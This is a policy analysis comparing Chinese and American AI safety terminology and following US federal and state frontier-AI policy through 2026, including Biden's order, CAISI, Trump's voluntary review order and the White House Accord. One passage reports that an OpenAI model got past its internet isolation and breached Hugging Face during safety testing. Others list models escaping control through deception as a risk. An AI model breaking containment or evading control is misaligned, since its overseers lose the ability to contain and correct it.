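The two countries' documents agreed at least moderately on every major risk except privacy. Despite moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities, they differed in an important way on how to assess them. A state-linked Chinese institute that tested models for hazardous chemicals classified the topic under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model could pass a content test by refusing direct questions and still help a user who splits the task into harmless-looking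 steps.

The American documents also contained much more about models that escape human control, although Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about this in China. Only the American documents included persuasion by AI as a separate danger. Chinese rules already covered algorithms that can sway public opinion, so the researchers thought Beijing might come to share this concern.

The study left out international declarations, so it mostly captures what each side tells its own people, which is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. But 13 of the 30 Chinese documents came from companies, and company papers are weak evidence of what a government means. The American sample has a different weakness, since 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order that Trump has since revoked.

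### The American word has moved too

Under Biden, "safety" had a wide meaning. His executive order covered biased decisions by algorithms and threats to privacy as well as biological weapons and cyber attacks. In the American word network, "right", "privacy", "bias" and "discrimination" are among the better-connected words, which reflects the civil-rights side of that meaning.

The second Trump administration at first avoided the word "safety." Siddiqui and colleagues call this the most notable shift they had seen by early 2025, and they quote Vice President JD Vance: "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." They also found that much had stayed the same despite the new language, including export controls on chips and the wish to shape global technical standards. The government's testing institute later replaced "Safety" in its name with "Standards and Innovation." Trump's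 June 2026 order has "security" in its title and focuses on cyber skills, so it does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen.

Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more weight on national security and crime. Zhao uses this to show that English speakers treat "safety" and "security" as different. The renaming also shows how easily a government can move between them. American usage in 2026 covers less than it did in 2023 and has moved closer to the national-security sense of *anquan*.

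Cyber attacks are a frontier risk, so the change is not simply a retreat. But an American who claims that China doesn't mean what "we" mean by safety now has to specify whether "we" refers to the US government of 2023 or of 2026.

### Does China mean something else?

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, overstated how much the two countries agree when he wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that promised safety testing. Ten of them also contributed to the national standard with the 31 risks, so they knew that "safety testing" in China includes testing for political content. Some Western researchers nevertheless took the pledge as a sign of agreement about catastrophic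 risks.

China Media Project also looked at sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The group then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some, but also praised the government's work and steered the user towards government-sponsored programmes.

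The test put only a few questions to three models, and the sample questions were a commercial supplement to the standard. Both still support the view that political control is part of what *anquan* means in practice. But they are little evidence of whether *anquan* leaves out the dangers that worry people like Clark, since a government can censor chatbots and also fear biological weapons.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of the standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft dropped it. The list now in force has no such item. The drafters had thought about the risk and left it out. They haven't explained why, but they may have meant to deal with it elsewhere.

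China did name it elsewhere, along with loss of human control, in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think the document is aimed mainly at Chinese readers. The authorities released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to new domestic standards. According to China Daily (2025), Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar in Beijing, wrote that AI governance must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. This concern is very close to what Western researchers mean by AI safety.

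The Chinese vocabulary is still unsettled. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" over AI in Chinese literature. The glossary distinguishes between a system ceasing to follow its rules and people losing their ability to manage it. An ordinary malfunction could count as the first, so even this phrase has to be read in context.

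Some official Chinese texts plainly mean what Clark means by AI safety, so the claim that China means something else by the term is not true in general. The claim is much more accurate about China's priorities, because the framework is not binding and Sheehan and Singer write that the main driver of the binding rules has been control of politically sensitive content.

### Which statements can be compared

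Statements that name a particular harm are good for comparison because they depend least on the translation of *anquan*. Texts that both governments accepted are even better. One is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledges possible catastrophic harm from misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

Three other comparisons seem fair:

- On human control, Xi's words in Washington can stand beside American statements about the same thing. His call in the talks with Trump to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, reported in Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), is harder to match, because "misuse" could include dissent.
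- On biological and chemical weapons, China's framework addresses the same danger as Biden's order. The order was a directive to federal agencies and the framework is only guidance, so its closer match in rank is the voluntary risk framework from America's standards agency, NIST.
- On cyber attacks, the framework can be set against Trump's order of June 2026, with the same caution about rank.

The 31-risk standard is a fair measure of what China does about harmful content, bias and privacy. It makes no promise about frontier risk, so it can't be judged as keeping or breaking one. General commitments to "AI safety" from Beijing or "AI security" from Washington are too broad to check if they name no harm.

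## The US turn of 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 named specific harms and set deadlines for specific officials to address them, which makes it easier to check than most government statements on AI. It shows that US practice on frontier risk already fell short of the government's statements before Donald Trump returned to office.

### What Biden's order required

The strictest part of Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", defined as broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, presumably because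 users often find ways around them.

The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to require the developers of such models to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protect the training from sophisticated attackers
- who holds the model weights, and how they protect those
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

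Commerce was also supposed to define exactly which models the duty covered. In the meantime, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the main threshold in

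$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

The training would take longer in practice because clusters run well below their maximum speed. The main threshold was probably higher than the amount of computation used to train any model released by then, so Biden was preparing for the next generation of models while asking little of existing ones.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about securing supplies for national defence, to require the companies to report. He justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This justification is a little strained, since companies would mostly be reporting on dangers, but the Act gave the duty a firmer basis than a voluntary promise.

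Biden used a different law, on economic emergencies, for cloud computing. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyber attacks. This part of the order addressed foreign adversaries as well as safety, so the two aims were already mixed before the 2025 turn.

### The gap before 2025

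On frontier risk, Biden's record does poorly on the four tests.

**Rule.** The order provided for a binding duty to report. It did not make a model's release depend on what the reports contained.

**Resources.** Biden made the Energy Department's plan for testing tools subject to "available appropriations". The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, studied AI risks and offered guidance on reducing them, but it had no statute of its own. In June 2026, a House committee was still trying to establish its successor in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

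The order's reporting section specifies no penalty, and there is no public sign that Commerce punished any company under it. Commerce had little time to do so, because it had until late January 2024 to impose the reporting requirement and Trump revoked the order a year later.

**Cost.** Biden never put this to the test. A company could have reported an alarming result and released the model the next day.

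The voluntary commitments Biden obtained from companies in 2023 don't fill these gaps, because the White House could not enforce them either. Biden's order promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in its title, but its provisions on the most dangerous models mainly gave the government information. They fell short of that promise, though the information could have been the basis for stronger rules later.

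### From revocation to the Paris speech

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many Biden-era actions at once. The AI order is item (ggg) on its list, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. If the lettering has no gaps, that makes it the 59th item.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears only once in the Federal Register text (2025), in the title of Biden's order. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy, and grant exemptions from those actions in the meantime. A safety measure could survive this review if it didn't conflict with the policy,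 but the order didn't require anyone to assess how much risk the measure reduced.

Trump later described the revocation in stronger terms. In his December order on state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a strong description of an order that mainly required AI developers to file reports. He also attributed the revocation to Executive Order 14179, although it had happened three days earlier under the other order.

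Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His line about "hand-wringing" became the best-known part of the speech, but near the end he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

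Vance therefore gave safety a lower priority without renouncing it. His caveat is almost impossible to check because he named no risk that still concerned him and no measure he would keep. He was more specific about foreign threats, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and to block authoritarian governments from using AI against other countries.

### A new name for the institute

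On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

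Lutnick said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also listed foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. His list omits Biden's third example, a model that evades human control. "Such as" leaves room for it, but "demonstrable" could exclude it, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

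Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a continued commitment to standards but found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the center was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted the more favourable view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

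The center's later work gives some support to both views. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI. Two are about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one is about tracking competition with China, and the others cover secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. But it also describes staff testing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Agreements with frontier companies gave staff access to models before release and permission to try to bypass the safeguards. So the testing continued, but the government's stated reasons for it had more to do with competition.

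### The safety items in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline in Executive Order 14179. Much of the plan is about removing obstacles. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, includes recommendations to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, reopen some decisions of the consumer protection agency, and delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk framework.

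The AI Action Plan addresses frontier risk more than the Paris speech would suggest. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. It recommends safety work in several areas, and officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

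Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence on 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. The main safety items had gone as follows:

| Recommendation | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, together with developers | Testing under way |
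| Publish guidance on evaluating AI | Draft guidelines released |
| Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce this | No new enforcement mechanism found |
| Help DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers | No mechanism found |
| Start a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Not mentioned by the Wilson Center or NIST |

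Testing has made the most progress. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes a similar provision in the Biden-era National Security Memorandum on AI. CAISI leads a taskforce on testing that includes the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. The AI Action Plan had argued that American models would give the earliest warning of new dangers because America was ahead. But the Wilson Center names three evaluations, all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). CAISI shares some results with companies confidentially, so it may know much more about American models than the public does. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results.

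The testing looked less secure by November 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said the center was tiny, had no permanent leader, and no longer published its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

On biosecurity, a 2024 framework already required federally funded researchers to buy from DNA suppliers that attest to screening. The plan went further and called for enforcement instead of reliance on voluntary attestation. A year later, the Wilson Center could find only the 2024 framework, though it acknowledged that some of the work might not be public.

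Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. The plan gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the lead on this research, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. NIST's presentation lists the plan's recommendations that NIST was working on, and the one on interpretability isn't among them. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because DARPA could be doing the research without CAISI.

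The plan mostly directs the government, so even if agencies had completed every item in the table, AI developers would have had no new duty to test their models or report on them.

### How withdrawing a promise can shrink a gap

An analyst can compare a government's practice with what it says now or with what the same country said earlier. Withdrawing a promise can narrow the gap between statements and practice only in the first comparison.

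Three American promises show how much this matters:

| Measure | Biden's policy | Trump's 2025 plan | Federal practice in 2026 | Gap against the current promise | Gap against the earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on the largest models | Promised | Dropped | None | No | Yes |
| Government testing for cyber and biological risks | Promised | Promised | Under way, with companies' consent | Small | Small |
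| Screening of DNA orders | Attestation | Enforcement | Attestation | Yes | No |

On his first day, Trump revoked the order that made reports on frontier models mandatory, so practice no longer fell short of current promises on reporting. The government then had less information about those models than the order would have given it, and comparing practice with the earlier promise shows that loss. On DNA screening, Trump's plan was more ambitious than the policy he inherited, so a comparison with the earlier promise alone would miss his administration's failure to deliver the plan.

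Comparing a government's practice with its current statements is the better way to find out whether it keeps its word, but this method favors governments that promise little.

Earlier statements are more useful for seeing whether protection has weakened, but using them this way assumes that the earlier promises were good. If Biden's reporting rule was a mistake, for example, dropping it was a correction.

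Xi Jinping still promises to keep AI under human control, while the United States has dropped some of its commitments. If we measured both countries only against their current statements, China could look worse simply because it kept making promises. A fair comparison has to measure US practice against both its current statements and its earlier commitments, and set both gaps beside China's.

The same check applies to Beijing, which also quietly dropped chemical and biological weapons from its generative AI standard. Someone who read only the final standard would not notice the omission.

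### Was the turn justified?

The Trump administration thinks the old approach was premature, too burdensome and helpful to competitors. These arguments are stronger against some kinds of regulation than others.

America's AI Action Plan says that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Its main objection to Biden's order was that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a claim about where the order would have led. The worry was reasonable, because governments that write detailed rules for a technology they don't understand can easily regulate the wrong thing, and a threshold based on computing power may become a poor guide to danger as training gets more efficient. But if nobody understands frontier models well, that is also a reason to collect more information about them, as Biden's reporting duty would have done.

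In Paris, Vance made the argument about burdens, saying that European privacy law costs small firms a great deal and that some companies block European users. He also told leaders to be suspicious when big companies ask for safety regulation, because rules can protect them from smaller rivals. These are serious objections to rules that apply to everyone, but they have much less force against a duty that began at 10²⁶ operations, since hardly any of the start-ups and graduate students he wanted to protect could afford to train such a model. The lower threshold for biological models might have caught some smaller developers.

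The argument about competitors is that the US must not slow down, because the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and get most of the benefits. A licensing system that held back new models for months could reduce the US lead. But filing reports would have taken much less time, and Biden's order did not require anyone to wait for approval.

Some criticism of the new policy was too broad to test against the record of one order. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), for example, mentioned warnings that the international dispute over AI could secure human progress for generations or lead to its downfall. A narrower and more convincing criticism is that the administration had a decent case against the strict regime it feared, but a weaker one against the reporting duty it actually revoked.

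Events in 2026 made that duty look more useful. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that advances in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security seem prescient, but that the White House's response to security problems had departed from the plan. By then Trump had signed his June order inviting developers to give the government early access to models with strong cyber skills. He was asking companies to volunteer some of the same kind of information that Biden had tried to require.

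## US federal policy since the turn: voluntary testing and limits on state law

The White House turned back to AI safety in 2026 mostly because of one model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and held back from general release. By early May, an administration that had set out to free AI from government constraints was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

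Anthropic decided on its own to hold the model back. The federal government had no general power to require it or any other company to do so. For the rest of the year, the White House tried to address this gap through voluntary arrangements, while also trying to stop states from writing their own rules.

### The order that Trump pulled

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May, but told reporters that day that he had postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects of it". He said the US was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

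Trump signed a revised version of the executive order twelve days later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cites two officials who said senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely.

The clearest change was to the government's review period before a model's release, which fell from up to 90 days in the earlier draft to up to 30 in the signed order. SiliconANGLE describes the final order as narrower in scope, while WIRED found few other changes of substance. According to an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

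WIRED also writes that the earlier proposal would have required companies to give access, which would make the retreat much larger. But if the leaked draft was nearly identical to the final order, it was probably voluntary too. Roll Call reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them, so the requirement may have been in an even earlier version.

Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 makes it easier for companies to volunteer, since one that releases a new model every few months could lose most of a product cycle to a 90-day wait. It also gives the government's testers a third as long to find problems.

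### A threshold that only the government can see

Trump opened the June order, as published on the White House website, by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The rest of the order is consistent with that, since AI developers can choose whether to take part. Its binding instructions apply to people who work for the government. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency has to issue directives that civilian agencies must follow to protect their systems.

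The voluntary testing system depends on the National Security Agency's classified benchmark for "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because the benchmark is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

Under the order, the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", who in turn get it early so that they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some news reports describe the review as taking place up to 30 days before public release, but the government's head start over the public could be longer. Early access makes sense for cyber risk, because defenders can patch a flaw before attackers get a model that finds it. It would help much less with a model that could design a pathogen,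 because a population can't be protected against a new pathogen in a month.

A clause in Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing under that order, though licensing would be the obvious next step. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expects that companies could come to feel they have to join the voluntary system. Once most competitors submit their models, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. That is plausible, but companies are most likely to break with a custom when they have the most to gain, for instance when a company thinks a month's delay would let a competitor overtake it.

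The order gave officials 60 days to design the system, and they presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, explains. By these accounts:

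- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had clearly defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mixture of officials from different agencies will review it.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.
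- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the system.

The limit on employees is potentially the strictest item. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and earlier proposals for regulating AI tended to ignore this period. The omission of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nolan notes that it excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would have had little influence over those anyway.

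Critics with opposing views on regulation attacked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Their views of how strict the system is conflict, and outsiders can't determine which is right without the text.

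### The export-control order on Fable 5

According to an Asia Society briefing, the administration used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. If that is right, the federal government imposed a binding restriction on a frontier company at least once that year. The administration didn't need a new AI law to do so, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export and can therefore apply inside the country as well as abroad.

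This account is second-hand and deserves less weight than the orders whose text is public. If it is accurate, the administration was willing to make a leading American company lose customers because it did not trust a model's safeguards, which goes further than anything in the June order. But the measure depended on who was using the model. It did nothing about American criminals, who could get around the same safeguards as a foreign adversary. The restriction looks mainly like an attempt to keep an American advantage out of foreign hands, with safety as part of the reason.

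### CAISI's year

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should have gained most from the new interest in safety. In May it reportedly agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to vet their new models before release, concentrating on cyber and biological risks. CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, so the blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026) overstates the agreement when it describes it as the arrival of a "federal gatekeeper".

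The centre meanwhile struggled to keep a director. In April the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. By comparison, OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September, as Basu noted.

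CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. CAISI may have a good reason, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks might help attackers, but it could leave out those details and still report whether the model's safeguards had held. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because it would rather deal with one competent federal tester than with many states.

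In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the old name remains more familiar.

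Being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that it could also lead officials to soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. This worry is much more serious now that CAISI has stopped publishing its results, because outsiders can't check whether they changed after the move.

### The White House Accord

During the summer, several companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own, all connected with safety testing. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September.

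Six people signed the accord alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed on dates for these layers at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force.

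| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from entering systems they shouldn't | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
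| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the other three layers | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet its hiring deadline by engaging an auditor on December 31 and still learn nothing about its models for a year.

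The standard the auditors will apply is a bigger problem. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised "minimum internal standards for internal controls". If each company writes its own standards, an auditor can confirm that it follows them without judging whether they are any good. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could help if those standards are demanding.

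Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices. The voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023 had the same weakness. The accord improves on them in one respect, because anyone will be able to see by February whether a company has named an auditor and convened a board committee, provided the company announces this.

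Even the people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both views are compatible with the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated the December dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and JD Vance and Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its jobs is to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). This division may explain some of the year's policy reversals, such as an order that Trump cancelled and then signed within two weeks.

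### Three attempts to override the states

While federal policy on frontier models became somewhat more cautious, the administration's opposition to state AI laws hardly changed.

The first big attempt to override state laws that regulate AI came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them. The Senate turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Republicans who disliked regulation joined Democrats in opposing the ban because they also wanted states to be able to protect children, artists and consumers. Supporters of pre-emption tried to add it to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

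Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He could not cancel state AI laws, so he tried to make them harder for states to keep. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the two independent agencies that regulate communications and consumer protection to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.

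A court can strike down a state law only if it conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law, and there was hardly any federal law on frontier AI. The executive can attach conditions to federal funding only if Congress has authorized it to do so. But a lawsuit can affect policy long before it is decided, because legislators in other states may decide that a bill isn't worth the trouble.

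The third attempt went back to Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework based on six principles. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) mentions child protection and the energy costs of data centres among the framework's subjects, and reports that the administration wanted it to supersede existing state laws. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary that an editor had not yet reviewed, the framework would do this without creating a new regulator.

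There is a respectable argument for pre-emption. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a company facing several reporting systems may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. A good national law would also protect people in states that have no AI law. The Senate bill under negotiation in September 2026, which paired pre-emption with federal power over unsafe models, is an example of how this could work.

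The administration got the sequence wrong. The moratorium, the December order and the March framework would all have weakened or removed state duties without first putting comparable federal duties on frontier developers. If the aim was one good safety rule instead of many, Trump could have asked Congress for that rule and made pre-emption depend on it. The December order did ask for a federal framework, but it also directed lawyers to challenge the state laws before one existed.

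### The state laws that remain

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. The oldest is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. It adopts the threshold from Biden's revoked order, 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyber attacks by a model acting without real human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. These are close to the three dangers Biden named, so California law keeps some of the federal policy that Trump dropped in January 2025.

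*New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describe the other two.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
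| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation. These sums are small for companies that raise billions, so the fines probably matter less than the embarrassment and legal trouble that would come with them.

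The duties are mostly to publish, report and submit to audits. They would give the public more information about a dangerous model, but they fall far short of requiring a licence. They also overlap a good deal with the accord. Illinois will require an independent audit more than a year after the accord's signatories have promised to hire an auditor, but the Illinois requirement will be legally binding.

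### Does state law count as American policy?

Apart from restrictions aimed at foreigners, the only binding safety rules the United States had for developers of frontier models in 2026 were these state laws, one in force and two about to take effect. An assessment of the American record therefore depends heavily on whether it includes them.

State laws belong in any account of how well American law protects people. California's law applies to companies whose models people use everywhere, and people in Ohio or Beijing can also read the safety frameworks published to comply with it. A foreign observer who wants to know whether OpenAI has to report a serious incident should care more about the answer than about which American government imposes the requirement. Letting states act is also a normal part of the American constitutional system, so it would be odd to treat their laws as an accident.

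It would be even stranger to give the Trump administration credit for the state laws. Its attempt to remove one is, if anything, evidence that the federal government doesn't mean what it says about safety. If the administration wanted outside audits enough to ask for them in September 2026, it could have welcomed the state that had made them compulsory in July.

The comparison with China should therefore treat US federal and state policy separately. China's central government speaks and legislates for the whole country and can annul local rules that conflict with national law, so the US federal government is the right counterpart when judging whether each country's safety statements are sincere. A comparison of how much protection each country provides should also include US state law, though Congress could override it with a single statute.

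### The four tests in 2026

The federal government still has no binding rule on AI safety, since the June order and the accord are both voluntary. People who see a real return to safety can answer that institutions often come before rules. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The 2026 system includes more companies and rests on a presidential order, and Congress could make it compulsory fairly easily. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have already proposed mandatory reviews run by the Energy Department.

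The National Security Agency is large and very good at cyber operations, which the June order emphasizes. CAISI knows more about the other dangers, but it has only $10 million, an acting director and a shrinking public role. A government preparing for biological misuse or loss of control would probably have strengthened CAISI first.

There is no federal enforcement because the federal government has set no binding safety rules for AI developers. The June order calls for prosecuting hackers, which doesn't affect how companies build their models. At the state level, New York and Illinois have not begun enforcement, and California's law has been in force for less than a year.

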